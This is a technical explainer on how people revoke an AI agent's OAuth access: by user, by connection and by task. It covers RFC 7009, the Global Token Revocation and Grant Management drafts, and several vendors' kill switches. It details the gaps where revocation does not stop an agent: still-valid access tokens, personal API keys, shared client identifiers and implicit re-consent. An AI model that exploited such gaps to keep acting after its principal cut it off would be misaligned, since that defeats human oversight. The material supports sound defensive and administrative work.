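# Revoking an AI agent's access quickly: by user, by connection and by task

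## What an AI agent's access consists of and what revoking it means

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide on actions, such as reading a mailbox, filing an expense claim or changing code in a repository, and then carries them out on outside services. It needs permission from a principal, the person or organization on whose authority it acts, and credentials that prove this permission to each service. Revoking an agent's access means withdrawing the permission and making the credentials stop working. These are separate events, often some time apart. An agent may hold credentials from several unrelated servers, none of which has a list of the others.

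Such credentials usually come from OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act for a user at another without learning the user's password. Hardt (2012) specified the version in general use, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. Its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), is unfinished and reached draft 16 in September. OAuth was created partly to allow revocation. Hardt pointed out that when users gave applications their passwords, they could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

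Agents fit into this scheme with little adjustment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as another client application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting models to tools and data, does the same in its draft specification, where the server offering a tool acts as an OAuth resource server and the software calling it acts as an OAuth client.

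### One connection, from consent to API call

Dana, a hypothetical user, has two agents. Her assistant agent has connections to her mail, her calendar and her employer's expenses system. Her coding agent has connections to a code host and the same calendar. A connection here is the working link between one user, one agent and one service, so Dana has five. The assistant is running two tasks: booking a trip, which uses all three of its connections, and compiling a weekly digest, which uses mail and calendar. The assistant makes two calls a second and access tokens last one hour, so it makes 7,200 calls in the lifetime of one token.

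Dana pressed "connect" in the assistant to link it to the expenses system. The assistant is the client, the software registered to request tokens. It sent her browser to the expenses system's authorization server, which records what users have permitted and issues tokens accordingly. To identify her, that server relied on her employer's identity provider, a separate server that logs her in. Dana approved the request, and the authorization server stored a grant, its record of the permissions this one user gave this one client.

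Her browser then returned to the assistant with a temporary code, which the assistant exchanged at the authorization server for an access token and a refresh token. The assistant presents the access token on every call to the resource server, in this case the expenses API, which decides whether to accept the call. The refresh token lasts longer and is used only to get new access tokens. When the access token expires and the API returns an error, the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. Refresh tokens never go to resource servers. This cycle can repeat for weeks without Dana, which suits agents because, as the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes them, their tasks span several systems and run over extended periods. The July 2026 revision of MCP documents how clients can request refresh tokens.

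The records of this connection are therefore spread across up to four places. The identity provider has Dana's login session but has no record of the grant unless someone has linked the two. The authorization server has the grant and can recognize the refresh token. The assistant, or the company that runs it, has both tokens. The expenses API may have no record, only a way to check the tokens it receives.

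Because of this division, Dana's agents keep their access when she signs out everywhere, though users commonly assume they lose it. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019), a blog post about Google's cloud platform, explains that the browser session serves to start the authorization, after which the lifetimes of the session and the refresh token are independent.

In this example, each of the four services runs its own authorization server. OAuth also allows one authorization server to issue tokens for several services, as a large provider of both mail and calendar might do, but an agent often connects to services from different companies. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July accommodates this by requiring every MCP server to publish metadata and clients to use it to find the server's authorization server. Dana's five grants are held on four authorization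 servers, and the calendar's holds two of them, one for each agent.

Some agent access does not work this way. Under Model Context Protocol, authorization is optional, and local connections, where the tool runs on the same machine as the agent, should take their credentials from the environment, typically a key that somebody placed there. An agent acting on its own behalf can obtain tokens with its client credentials alone, so there is no user's grant to withdraw. South noted that agents bypass API authorization altogether when they operate a browser as a person would. In all these cases, revoking access means replacing a key, disabling a client or ending a login session, and the OAuth mechanisms described here are of little help.

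### Two kinds of access token

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends largely on the type of access token, which OAuth does not prescribe. A self-contained token carries its own permissions and a signature, so a resource server can verify it without contacting the issuer. A reference token is an identifier for information that the issuer holds, including whether the token is still valid. The resource server has to look up that information, for instance through introspection, a standard query to the authorization server about one token.

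Hardt and colleagues explain why it is attractive to put the permissions into the token. The authorization server evaluates its policies once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate it. The resource server doesn't have to synchronize policies or call a central server on every request. The drawback is that if Dana revokes access, the resource server keeps applying the old policy until it receives a new token. If the expenses API accepts self-contained tokens and checks only their signature and expiry, a one-hour token that the assistant obtained one minute before the revocation keeps working for another 59 minutes.

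The revocation window is the time between when the issuer records a revocation and when the last resource server stops accepting the credential. Online validation, checking a token's current status when it is used, can make this window very short. Without online validation, the window can last for the rest of the token's lifetime, so issuers keep access tokens short-lived. In a blog post about a contribution to the MCP specification, the vendor Arcade gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime.

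### Three acts that people call revocation

When someone says that they have cut off an agent, they may have done any of three things.

They may have stopped new tokens from being issued by ending the grant or the refresh token. The assistant then can't renew its access without a new authorization, but the access token it already has may remain valid until it expires. Hardt and colleagues require the authorization server to authenticate the user during a new authorization, but say only that it "may" ask for consent. A server that ended the refresh token but kept the grant might therefore reconnect the assistant without showing Dana a consent screen.

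Invalidating an agent's access token achieves little on its own if the agent still has a refresh token. The next call fails, the client's software treats the failure as an ordinary expiry, and it uses the refresh token to get a new access token one request later. The client receives no indication that a person wanted it to stop.

Or they may have stopped the agent's process, by closing the application or by killing the job on the operator's machines. Of the three acts, only this one interrupts the agent's planning and stops it from making new decisions. But the credentials stay valid. OAuth tokens are bearer tokens by default, which means anyone with a copy can use them, so a restarted process or a thief can continue to use the agent's access. Conversely, an agent whose expenses token is no longer valid is still running, and it may keep using mail and calendar.

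Fully revoking an agent's access requires all three. For a compromised or retired agent, South adds the step of removing its identity, because an agent with revoked credentials can keep its registration and trust relationships, which someone could use later.

### The three cuts Dana may want

Suppose the assistant starts doing something wrong. What Dana wants to end depends on what she thinks has happened.

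If she suspects that someone has taken over her account, she wants to revoke all her agents' access, which consists of five grants on four servers, held by two clients. If she distrusts only the assistant, she wants to end its three grants and leave the coding agent running, with its own link to the calendar intact. She may also want to end just one connection, such as the assistant's access to expenses. If she trusts the assistant but the trip is cancelled, she wants to end the trip task and keep the digest.

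The last request is the hardest to meet, although it sounds the most modest. Revoking the expenses grant would not affect the digest, because only the trip depends on that grant. But both tasks use the mail and calendar grants, and the authorization servers have no record that there are two tasks. If Dana revokes the mail grant to end the trip's use of mail, the digest ends too.

Revocation is also difficult because different parties control different parts of the agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review preprint by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, observes that the user who requests a task, the component that chooses an action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. Dana has the authority to revoke access but doesn't hold the tokens. The assistant's operator holds them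 and can stop the process. Each of the four authorization servers can end only the grants it issued. Her employer's administrators control the identity provider, which may not govern access to a personal calendar.

### The baseline: OAuth Token Revocation

The only finished standard for an OAuth revocation request is RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. In it, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) defined an extra address on the authorization server where a client can send a token it no longer needs. They had in mind a user logging out, changing identity or uninstalling an application. They wrote that the specification is not, in general, intended to counter token theft and abuse.

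To revoke a token, the client submits it to the server, optionally with a hint about whether it is an access or a refresh token, and identifies itself with its own credentials. The server checks those credentials and that it issued the token to this client, then invalidates the token. A wrong hint does no harm, because the server must then search its other token types. In Dana's case, the assistant would send its expenses refresh token to the expenses authorization server. Dana cannot send the request herself because she has neither the token nor the client's credentials. Cutting off the whole assistant takes three such requests to three servers, and cutting off both agents takes five requests and the cooperation of both clients.

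What else falls with the submitted token is mostly up to the server. IETF standards distinguish "must", which binds, from "should", which allows exceptions for good reason, and from "may", which leaves a free choice. In RFC 7009 they work out as follows:

- The server must support revoking refresh tokens, and it should support revoking access tokens.
- If the client submits a refresh token and the server supports revoking access tokens, the server should also invalidate every access token based on the same grant.
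- If the client submits an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token as well.
- Whether the grant itself ends depends on the server's policy, though the document's introduction reads as if it always did.

Providers have used this latitude differently. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens* says that revoking either an access token or a refresh token also revokes the other. Stytch's *Revoke Token* says that revoking a refresh token also revokes the access token issued at the same time, which is narrower than revoking all access tokens under the grant. Both describe their endpoints as following RFC 7009. Lodderstedt and colleagues argued that such differences should cause no interoperability problems, because a client has to cope with sudden invalidation anyway. That is a fair answer for the client, but it doesn't help Dana, who wants to know what access has ended.

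She will not learn it from the reply. A server that has revoked the token returns HTTP status 200, the web's general code for success, and it returns the same 200 if the token was invalid to begin with. An assistant that submits last week's expired access token by mistake gets the same answer as one that submits the live refresh token. The client ignores the body of the response, so there is no room for a list of what else the server invalidated. The 200 also goes to the client, which for an agent under suspicion is the wrong recipient. (An error can be more informative: status 503 obliges the client to assume that the token still exists, and a server that cannot revoke access tokens has a specific error for that.)

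Even when a 200 response correctly confirms that the right token was revoked, it reflects only the authorization server's records, and the API may still accept the token. RFC 7009 describes invalidation as immediate but allows for a propagation delay during which some servers have received the update and others have not. MyFitnessPal warns that its systems may accept revoked tokens for a brief period. PubNub's *Why does revoking access not work immediately* explains that the company's servers cache valid tokens for 60 seconds, so an active token can keep working for up to a minute after it is revoked. At the assistant's pace, that is enough time for 120 calls.

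With self-contained tokens, the delay before revocation takes effect can be far longer. Immediate revocation then requires the authorization server to send some message to the resource server, which Lodderstedt and colleagues described in 2013 as "currently non-standardized". If a server does not support revoking access tokens, the assistant can submit its refresh token, correctly receive a 200 response, and keep filing expense claims for the rest of the hour. The standard forbids a client from using a token after the 200, but that rule works only if the software Dana is trying to stop follows it.

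RFC 7009 lets a cooperative client end one connection. Two newer drafts cover other cases. Global Token Revocation would let an identity provider or a security tool ask an authorization server to end all of one user's tokens. Grant Management gives each grant an identifier that the client can use to end it. Revocation by task still lacks a task handle, a single identifier that a server could use to find and end everything the agent may do for that task.

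| Cut | Target in Dana's case | Who can order it | Standard that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her agents | Five grants on four authorization servers | Dana at each server; her employer's administrators, for services tied to the identity provider | Global Token Revocation (draft), one authorization server at a time |
| One agent, the assistant | Three grants on three authorization servers | The assistant's operator; Dana at each server | RFC 7009 (2013) or Grant Management (draft), once per server |
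| One connection, assistant to expenses | One grant | The assistant, as client; Dana or the expenses system's administrators, at its authorization server | RFC 7009 (2013), by token; Grant Management (draft), by grant |
| The trip alone | No single record: the expenses grant, plus part of the mail and calendar grants that the digest also uses | The assistant's operator, by stopping the task; no authorization server can single it out | No finished standard; drafts propose forms of task handle |

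## Revoking every agent a user has authorized

If someone has taken over Dana's account, ending her five grants through RFC 7009 takes five requests, which her two agents have to send. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that needs no token and no help from the client. An outside party, such as the employer's identity provider or a security tool, names a user, and the authorization server revokes the tokens it has issued for that user, whichever client holds them. Parecki works for Okta, which sells identity providers, and his proposal is an unfinished IETF draft. Draft 06 dates from February 2026 and expired in August.

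The existing logout standards don't work well for agents. Under the Back-Channel Logout specification of OpenID Connect, a login protocol built on OAuth, the identity provider contacts a service directly to log a user out. Parecki points out that the service must then clear the user's sessions, but that the specification has no rule about access tokens and advises against revoking refresh tokens meant for offline access. An agent that works overnight depends on such a refresh token, so it may keep running after a back-channel logout. Front-Channel Logout goes through the user's browser and has no effect when no browser is open.

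### The request

The Global Token Revocation endpoint is an HTTPS address on the authorization server. The server should publish the address in its metadata, under the name `global_token_revocation_endpoint`, or its operator can give the address directly to the tools that will use it. The caller sends a POST request whose JSON body has a single property, `sub_id`, which identifies the user. Parecki gives examples of three forms:

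- `email` contains the user's email address.
- `opaque` contains the authorization server's own identifier for the user, which the caller must already know.
- `iss_sub` contains the address of the identity provider and the identifier it uses for the user. The authorization server can match this pair only if it has a record of it.

The identity provider at Dana's employer could cut her off from the expenses system by sending `{"sub_id": {"format": "email", "email": "dana@example.com"}}`. If she had registered with that system under another address, the server would not find her, and her agents would keep their access.

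The caller must also authenticate itself. For identity providers, Parecki recommends a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short set of statements with a digital signature. Its `iss` field identifies the identity provider, `sub` identifies the caller within it, and `aud` contains the exact address of the revocation endpoint. A unique identifier, `jti`, lets the server detect a repeated request. The timestamps `iat` and `exp` record when the JWT was created and when it expires, and the recommended interval is five minutes. The identity provider should sign the JWT with the same private key it uses for logins, so the authorization server can check the signature against public keys the provider has already published.

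The draft is inconsistent about repeated requests. Parecki writes in one place that the server "should" reject a `jti` it has seen before, and in another that it "must" check for one.

### What the server has to do

Once it has authenticated the caller and found the user, the authorization server has three duties:

1. It must revoke all the user's active refresh tokens.
2. It should invalidate all the user's access tokens.
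3. It must re-authenticate the user before it issues any new access or refresh tokens.

Revoking access tokens is recommended but not required, because some are self-contained. A server can delete a reference token from its storage, but to invalidate a self-contained token it would need an additional mechanism, such as a published list of token statuses. Parecki judged that requiring such a mechanism might burden implementers too much. Leaving access token revocation optional makes the endpoint easier to adopt, but it also means a server can comply fully while the agent continues to use its current access token until it expires.

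After a global revocation, the server may not issue tokens to any of the user's clients until the user has logged in again. RFC 7009 has no such requirement, so the client can start a new authorization at once, and a user who is still logged in may barely notice. Parecki does not specify whether a silent sign-in through a live session at the identity provider counts as logging in. If a server accepts one, an intruder who has hijacked Dana's session could reconnect her agents, so the employer should end that session first.

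The three duties do not include ending grants, so after Dana logs in again, the server may still reconnect an agent without asking for her consent. If she distrusts one of the agents, she has to find and end its grant.

### The 204 response and the completion notice

A server that accepts the request returns HTTP status 204, a success code with no response body. Parecki defines this to mean that revocation has begun. Some tokens may keep working for a while, for example because the server stores them in several places. A server that does not revoke access tokens at all may also return 204.

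Among the error codes, 400 means that the request was malformed or used an unsupported form of identifier, 401 means that the caller's authentication was invalid, and 403 means that the caller lacked sufficient permission. Status 404 means that the server did not find the user, and 422 means that it could not log the user out. For the person handling the incident, 404 and 422 are the codes to watch for, because the agents may still have all their access.

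Some callers need to know when revocation has finished. A security team might not want to restore an account while an old session is still active. Draft 06 added an optional completion notice, a "Session Revoked" event that the authorization server may send once it has revoked all the user's tokens and is enforcing the new login. The server sends it through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security events, over a channel that the caller and the server must have set up beforehand.

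Server metadata has no entry for this feature, so a caller has to learn from the server's documentation whether to expect a notice. Otherwise, a caller that receives no notice cannot tell whether revocation is still under way or the server never sends notices. Parecki also does not say what a server should do if it cannot invalidate self-contained tokens. It might send the notice after the last one expires, or never send it.

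### How someone could abuse the endpoint

One request to the endpoint can log a person out of every device, so someone who stole a caller's credentials could deny service to a whole company by repeatedly disconnecting its staff and all their agents. Parecki therefore recommends credentials that permit only revocation. A server with many corporate customers should also accept requests from each customer's identity provider only for that customer's users.

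The 404 response creates a smaller risk, because an attacker with a caller's credentials could try one address after another to find out who has an account. Parecki argues that every correct guess would also revoke that user's tokens, and a burst of revocations would probably stand out in the audit logs.

The receiving server may be malicious too. An application could set up an endpoint to collect the user identifiers and credentials sent with each request. If an identity provider used one long-lived credential everywhere, that application could replay it to log users out of other services. A JWT issued for a single endpoint address is useless elsewhere, because other servers must check the address and reject the token. This is a good reason to use the recommended method, although the draft also permits ordinary bearer tokens.

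### Dana's four requests

Suppose all four of Dana's authorization servers have the endpoint and accept requests from her employer's identity provider. At 10:00 an administrator suspects a takeover, and the identity provider sends one request to each server. The calendar's server has two grants but needs only one request, because the request identifies Dana and doesn't specify a client.

All five refresh tokens stop working. If the mail server uses reference tokens and deletes them, the assistant's next mail call fails. If the expenses API accepts self-contained tokens without validating them online, a token the assistant obtained at 9:59 works until 10:59, so the assistant could make up to 7,080 calls after the server returned a 204 response.

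When the last access tokens expire, both agents lose access, and so do Dana's phone, her desktop mail program and anything else that holds tokens for these accounts. Her browser sessions should end too. Parecki expects the user to be logged out of all devices, though his list of duties covers only tokens. Okta's *Build Universal Logout for your app*, a guide for developers who want their apps to receive these logout requests, explicitly adds session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in.

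Both of the assistant's tasks stop, including the weekly digest, which nobody suspected. The assistant cannot restart either one, because every server requires Dana to log in before it issues new tokens. If she is on a plane, the digest is delayed until she can log in. She must then reauthorize each agent for each of its services, five times in all. That much work is reasonable after a takeover but excessive for cancelling a trip.

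Okta explains that suspending or deleting Dana's account at the identity provider prevents future sign-ins but leaves existing sessions and tokens inside each application untouched. Revoking the tokens alone is not enough either, because an intruder who knows Dana's password can log in again. The employer needs to secure the account and revoke the tokens.

### What the requests miss

The draft covers OAuth tokens but not API keys. If Dana created a key at the code host and pasted it into the coding agent's settings, the agent can keep using it after all four servers have complied. Such keys can last a long time. According to *Managing API access tokens* by Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, its personal keys have no built-in expiry date, and only the owner can revoke one outright. An administrator can remove a key's access to the organization or remove the owner from the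 organization.

A request that names Dana also does not affect an agent that logs in with its own identity, even if she set it up and gives it all its work. Okta sells a product for managing such agents, but has given differing accounts of how quickly it can stop them. In a 2026 announcement, Okta described "Universal Logout for AI Agents" as a kill switch that can instantly revoke all access tokens when an agent strays from its task.

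An undated support article from Okta describes a slower, manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the associated authorization server. After that the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them. Automatic triggers are planned but not yet available. The article is the safer basis for planning because it gives the actual steps. Disabling an authorization server may affect other agents that rely on it.

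Finally, many servers do not have the endpoint, and others would reject the employer's request. Dana's calendar may be a personal account with no link to her employer. In that case, its server has no reason to accept the request, and both agents keep their calendar access until she revokes it herself.

### Universal Logout

Most of the visible adoption comes from Okta, whose Universal Logout feature sends a request of this kind to the applications an employee uses. *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) announced in August 2025 that Okta was extending the feature, with some restrictions, to everyone who buys its adaptive login product. These customers can trigger it only by hand. According to Okta's *Configure Universal Logout*, an administrator opens the user's record, chooses to clear the user's sessions and ticks a box to include other applications. If the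 administrator leaves the box unticked, Okta ends its own sessions and revokes the tokens it issued but does not invoke Universal Logout, so an agent with tokens from the expenses system's own server would be unaffected.

Customers with Okta's threat protection product can also set policies that trigger the logout automatically, although some triggers have a narrower effect. If a user is signed in on several devices and one device violates the global session policy, Okta revokes only the cookies and tokens for that device's session, according to Okta's *Universal Logout revocations*. Only two of the four triggers cover Okta's own API keys, and the table's row for custom authorization servers, which customers can set up to issue tokens for their own APIs, is blank.

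For applications that a customer has added itself, Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* requires support for the Global Token Revocation specification and signed JWTs. Developers who follow Okta's guide may build something slightly different from draft 06. The guide uses `subject` for the property that identifies the user, but Parecki renamed it `sub_id` in revision 03. A server that accepts only the current name would reject a request that uses the old one as malformed. The guide also defines success in one place as the application attempting the logout and in another as the user being logged out. The first definition matches the draft.

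Auth0, an identity service owned by Okta, provides a ready-made revocation endpoint. Auth0's *Global Token Revocation* specifies that a request to this endpoint revokes session cookies and refresh tokens but not access tokens.

Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* has 16 entries with full support, among them Google Workspace, Salesforce, Slack and Zoom, and 11 with partial support. Many entries link to the vendor's own, older interface, so these figures don't show how many servers have implemented the draft. The older interfaces also do different things. PagerDuty's deletes all OAuth delegations, which is what an administrator worried about agents would want, while Slack's resets a user's sessions. "Full support" doesn't guarantee that an agent's refresh token stops working, so an administrator would have to check each vendor's documentation.

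Okta lists Microsoft's products, including Microsoft 365, as having partial support because Universal Logout revokes only their refresh tokens. Sessions continue until the user signs out or the access tokens expire, and the expiry time varies by product. Parecki's draft permits this treatment of access tokens, so an application with only partial support on Okta's list can still meet the draft's requirements on that point.

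### Switches inside a single service

Some vendors have built emergency switches that cover only their own service. Buildkite's undated changelog entry *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes one that administrators can use during a suspected security incident. The switch revokes the OAuth tokens of everyone in the organization, including the administrator, and disconnects tools that reach Buildkite through the Model Context Protocol. Revocation runs in the background, and affected connections stay down until users authorize them again.

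In June 2026, the code host GitHub began letting enterprise owners revoke a single user's credentials and members revoke all their own in one action (*Self service credential revocation for incident response*, 2026). In August, it added the option to revoke just one type of credential and gave organization administrators the same controls (*Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). The strongest action, deletion, is available only for accounts that the user's company manages.

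| Switch | Whom it affects | What it ends | What it leaves working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildkite, revoke OAuth access | Everyone in one organization | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Personal API keys, build-agent tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token, access to other organizations |
| Buildkite, require single sign-on again | Members who must use single sign-on | Single sign-on sessions | API keys, build-agent tokens, all OAuth tokens |
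| GitHub, delete keys and tokens | One user or everyone in an enterprise with managed accounts | Personal access tokens, SSH keys, users' OAuth and GitHub App tokens | GitHub App installation tokens, most deploy keys, tokens for automated workflows |

The "build-agent tokens" in the table belong to the programs that run Buildkite's jobs, which don't necessarily involve AI. Personal API keys are the more serious exception, because an AI agent may well be using one.

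Buildkite's switch for revoking agents does not log anyone out, and it does not affect authorizations made after the administrator confirms the action. An intruder with an open browser session might therefore be able to reconnect an agent immediately, which the login requirement in Parecki's draft is meant to prevent. Buildkite's *Give agents only the access they need* also lists a separate switch for single sign-on, which ends the sessions but leaves the tokens. In an account takeover, an administrator would want to end the sessions first, then revoke the tokens, and then deal with the API keys.

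GitHub's deletion action covers the API keys that Global Token Revocation misses, so it would stop Dana's coding agent even if she had given it a key. It would not stop an agent that uses a GitHub App's installation token, which belongs to the app, not to a person. GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* warns that deletion works through the enterprise's members in batches and may also delete credentials that people create in the meantime, which is the reverse of Buildkite's timing problem. It advises waiting until the operation has finished before creating replacements. It reserves action against all members for major incidents, since restoring the broken automations could take months.

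A company without managed accounts can instead revoke the authorizations that let credentials reach resources protected by single sign-on. The credentials still work elsewhere on GitHub. GitHub requires the SAML login standard for this, so a company with neither managed accounts nor SAML can't take either action.

### Status of the draft

The IETF lists Parecki's draft as expired and archived, with 06 as the latest revision. It is an individual submission, and no working group appears to have adopted it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing in the standards process.

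The July 2025 revision of *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2025) expired on 29 January 2026, and draft 06 replaced it less than four weeks later, so a draft's expiry does not necessarily mean that Parecki has abandoned the work. An early version (Parecki, 2023) dates from November 2023. In almost three years, the proposal has had one author at one company, and the IETF has not adopted it.

The endpoint's details may change, which is a risk for any service that implements it now. Okta argues that the risk is small because much of the effort goes into the internal code that finds and revokes a user's tokens, and most of that code would also work with another request format. The argument is plausible, though Okta is the proposal's main backer. Any standard of this kind would require a service to be able to find all of one user's tokens.

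## Revoking one agent or one connection

If Dana distrusts only her assistant, she may want to end all three of its connections or just one, such as the link to expenses. To end the assistant's access for all its users, each service disables the client, and the service's authorization server then refuses every token request from the assistant. Dana can end her own grants, but only the company that runs a service can disable a client there, because doing so also disconnects people who are happy with the assistant.

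With RFC 7009, the assistant can revoke its refresh token for expenses, but the server may keep the underlying grant and let the assistant use it to reconnect later. An OpenID Foundation draft lets the assistant revoke the grant too.

### Grant Management for OAuth 2.0

Authorization servers store grants, but OAuth gives a client no way to refer to a specific one. The client finds out that a grant has ended only when a token refresh or an API call fails. *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0 (Draft)* (Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov, 2023) proposes giving each grant an identifier, the `grant_id`, and an address where the client can look up or revoke the grant.

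The idea comes from open banking, in which banks let a customer's chosen apps read account data or start payments. In the UK, an app gives up its access to an account by deleting an "account access consent", while in Australia it sends an "arrangement" identifier to a different kind of address. Lodderstedt and colleagues wanted one standard request to replace these two interfaces.

If the expenses system supported the draft, Dana's assistant would obtain a `grant_id` as follows:

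1. The assistant sends her browser to the authorization server as usual, but adds `grant_management_action=create` to the request.
2. Dana logs in and approves.
3. The assistant exchanges the temporary code for its tokens, and the server includes the `grant_id` in the same response.
4. The assistant stores the `grant_id` with the tokens.

The identifier must be unique on that server and should be hard to guess, but it is not a secret. The client may later send it through the user's browser, so implementers have to assume that attackers will see it. Knowing a `grant_id` therefore does not give anyone the right to use it, and the server still has to check which client is making the request.

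The assistant can later change the grant by sending Dana through authorization again with the existing `grant_id`. If the action is `merge`, the server adds the permissions she approves to those already in the grant. If it is `replace`, the grant then contains only the permissions she approves this time. In both cases the `grant_id` stays the same and the server invalidates the grant's earlier refresh tokens.

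Merging is convenient for an agent that needs more permissions as it works, but it makes revocation less precise. If Dana approves reading claims in May and filing them in June, a merged grant holds both permissions, and revoking it ends both. Merging is also easy to implement badly. *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0*, from Authlete, a company that sells software for building authorization servers, warns against pooling permissions from different approvals. A permission to change data at one service could then also apply to a payments service, where the user never approved it.

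The draft has no request for removing part of a grant. In the OpenID Foundation working group discussion *Grant Management*, one participant asked for a way to delete single permissions, and the group settled on `replace`. To stop the assistant from filing claims while still letting it read them, Dana would have to go through authorization again and approve the shorter list, and the assistant would have to start that process. A self-contained access token issued before the change still carries the old permission, so Lodderstedt and colleagues advise servers to revoke it by some separate means if they can't wait for it to expire.

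The assistant can look up or revoke a grant without involving the browser. To look it up, the assistant sends an HTTP GET request to the server's grant management address followed by the `grant_id`. It receives the current permissions and possibly the dates when the grant was created, last changed and due to expire. To revoke the grant, it sends a DELETE request to the same address and receives a 204 response with no content. The lookup needs an access token with the `grant_management_query` permission, and revocation needs one with `grant_management_revoke`. The draft doesn't specify how the assistant obtains these tokens.

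A DELETE request has a more predictable effect than RFC 7009:

| What may end | RFC 7009, if the client submits a refresh token | Grant Management, if the client deletes the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The grant | The server decides | Must end |
| Refresh tokens | The submitted token must end | All tokens under the grant must end |
| Access tokens | All under the grant should end, if the server supports revoking them | All under the grant should end |

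Access tokens are again the weak point. Authlete's own product keeps a database record for each token, which lets it revoke access tokens along with the refresh tokens.

Two restrictions limit the draft's use for agents. Only confidential clients, which can keep a secret that identifies them, may use it. A coding agent installed on Dana's laptop usually can't keep one, because anyone with the laptop can read the program's files. The draft also has no request that lists all of a client's grants. Lodderstedt and colleagues argue that such a list would be useless unless it identified the users, which would harm their privacy. An operator that wants to shut its agent down for everybody would therefore need to have stored every `grant_id` and send a separate DELETE request for each one.

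Grant Management is still a draft. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved a first Implementer's Draft, a version stable enough to build on and with some protection against patent claims, by 66 votes to 2, with 13 abstentions (Jones, 2021, *Implementer's Draft of FAPI Grant Management Approved*). The working group recommended a second Implementer's Draft in May 2023 (OpenID Foundation, 2023), the same month as version 03 of the text. Authlete has implemented the draft but expects implementations to differ considerably. The draft leaves it up to each server implementation whether a grant remains after everything in it has expired, and whether existing tokens change when their grant does.

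### When the user distrusts the client

Grant Management, like RFC 7009, relies on the client to send the request. Dana can't expect the assistant to revoke its own access if she suspects its operator or if an intruder controls it. Grant Management also mentions central dashboards where people could manage consents given to many services, but leaves them out of scope.

Dana therefore has to go to each service or ask its administrators, who use the service's own console or a proprietary API. The options differ from product to product.

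Descope sells identity software that companies can put in front of their MCP servers. Its revocation API can filter by client and user identifiers to select one user's grant to one agent, or by resource and user identifiers to select everything a user has authorized on one MCP server. The response contains the number of authorizations revoked, so an administrator who mistypes an identifier and gets a zero knows that nothing was revoked. The caller needs a management key for the company's project, which Dana wouldn't have.

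Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes two levels of revocation for AI applications that use the tools in Elastic's Agent Builder. Revoking a connection affects one user, who can reconnect by authorizing the application again. Revoking a client ends all its connections, and users can't reconnect until someone creates a new client and gives them its credentials. People can revoke connections they created themselves, so with Elastic, Dana could cut off her own assistant without an administrator.

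In Kibana, Elastic's management interface, an administrator needs a security management privilege to revoke other people's connections. Revoking a whole client is more disruptive, yet it appears to need a lesser privilege, since read access to Agent Builder is enough according to the same page. A company that relies on these controls should check who has that access. Before a client is revoked, Elastic shows how many connections will end and makes the administrator type the client's name to confirm.

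Keycard issues credentials to agents and can obtain tokens for them from outside providers such as GitHub. Keycard's *Revoke access* explains that an administrator can stop an agent that runs as its own application, with no user behind it, by deleting its credential. Keycard then refuses the agent's next token request. The document also states that Keycard has no control yet for stopping just one agent that acts for a user. The administrator can revoke the grant, which cuts off every tool that uses it for that user, or disable the user, which cuts off everything for that user.

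| What the administrator wants to end | Descope | Elastic | Keycard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's access through one agent | Client and user identifiers | Revoke the connection | No control yet |
| One user's access to one service through any agent | Resource and user identifiers | Select and revoke all the user's connections | Revoke the grant, for services behind an outside provider |
| One user's access through all agents | User identifier alone | Select and revoke all the user's connections | Disable the user |
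| One agent's access for all users | No combination listed; one request per user | Revoke the client | Delete the credential, for an agent with no user behind it |

Each control works only within one vendor's system. For example, Descope can end a user's authorizations "across every MCP server", but this covers only the MCP servers in the customer's Descope project.

How quickly revocation takes effect also differs. Elastic says that a revoked connection ends immediately, but that when an administrator revokes a client, its tokens stop working the next time they are validated. Keycard stops issuing new credentials and lets the old ones expire. In its example, a GitHub token already issued has about eight hours left. An application that asks Keycard for a credential on every call fails on its next call, but one that keeps the token can continue using it. If Dana's assistant kept the token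 and made two calls a second, it could make 57,600 more calls in eight hours.

A revoked agent may also regain access. Keycard lets companies configure an application with implicit consent, which means users see no approval screen. If a user of such an application runs the authorization process again, Keycard automatically recreates the revoked grant. To keep the agent disconnected, an administrator must also change that setting or disable the application.

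### Agents that share an identifier

An authorization server can revoke one agent's access only if its records distinguish that agent from others. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, a server typically finds an existing grant by combining the client's identifier with the user's. If two agents use the same client identifier for the same user, they share a grant, and the server can't end one agent's access without ending the other's.

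Suppose Dana's employer makes both her agents go through a broker, a service that holds the connections and hands out tokens as agents need them. The calendar's authorization server now has one grant for Dana instead of two, with the broker as the client, so it can't cut off the assistant alone. If Dana removes the broker in the calendar's settings, both the assistant and the coding agent lose access to the calendar.

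The broker could solve this by refusing only the assistant's requests. It would need to identify each agent that requests a token and apply a rule for that agent and user together. Keycard's audit log records both the application and the user it acted for, but Keycard does not yet have a control for blocking that combination. Keycard also advises customers who want to cut off GitHub completely to remove Keycard's access in GitHub's settings, which would stop all the user's agents that depend on that connection.

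The same thing happens without a broker if a company's product lets each customer set up several agents. Dana might have one agent for travel and another for invoices, both registered with her mail provider under the product's name. The provider's list of connected apps would show one entry for both. The API's logs wouldn't show which agent made a call either, because both would use the same client identifier.

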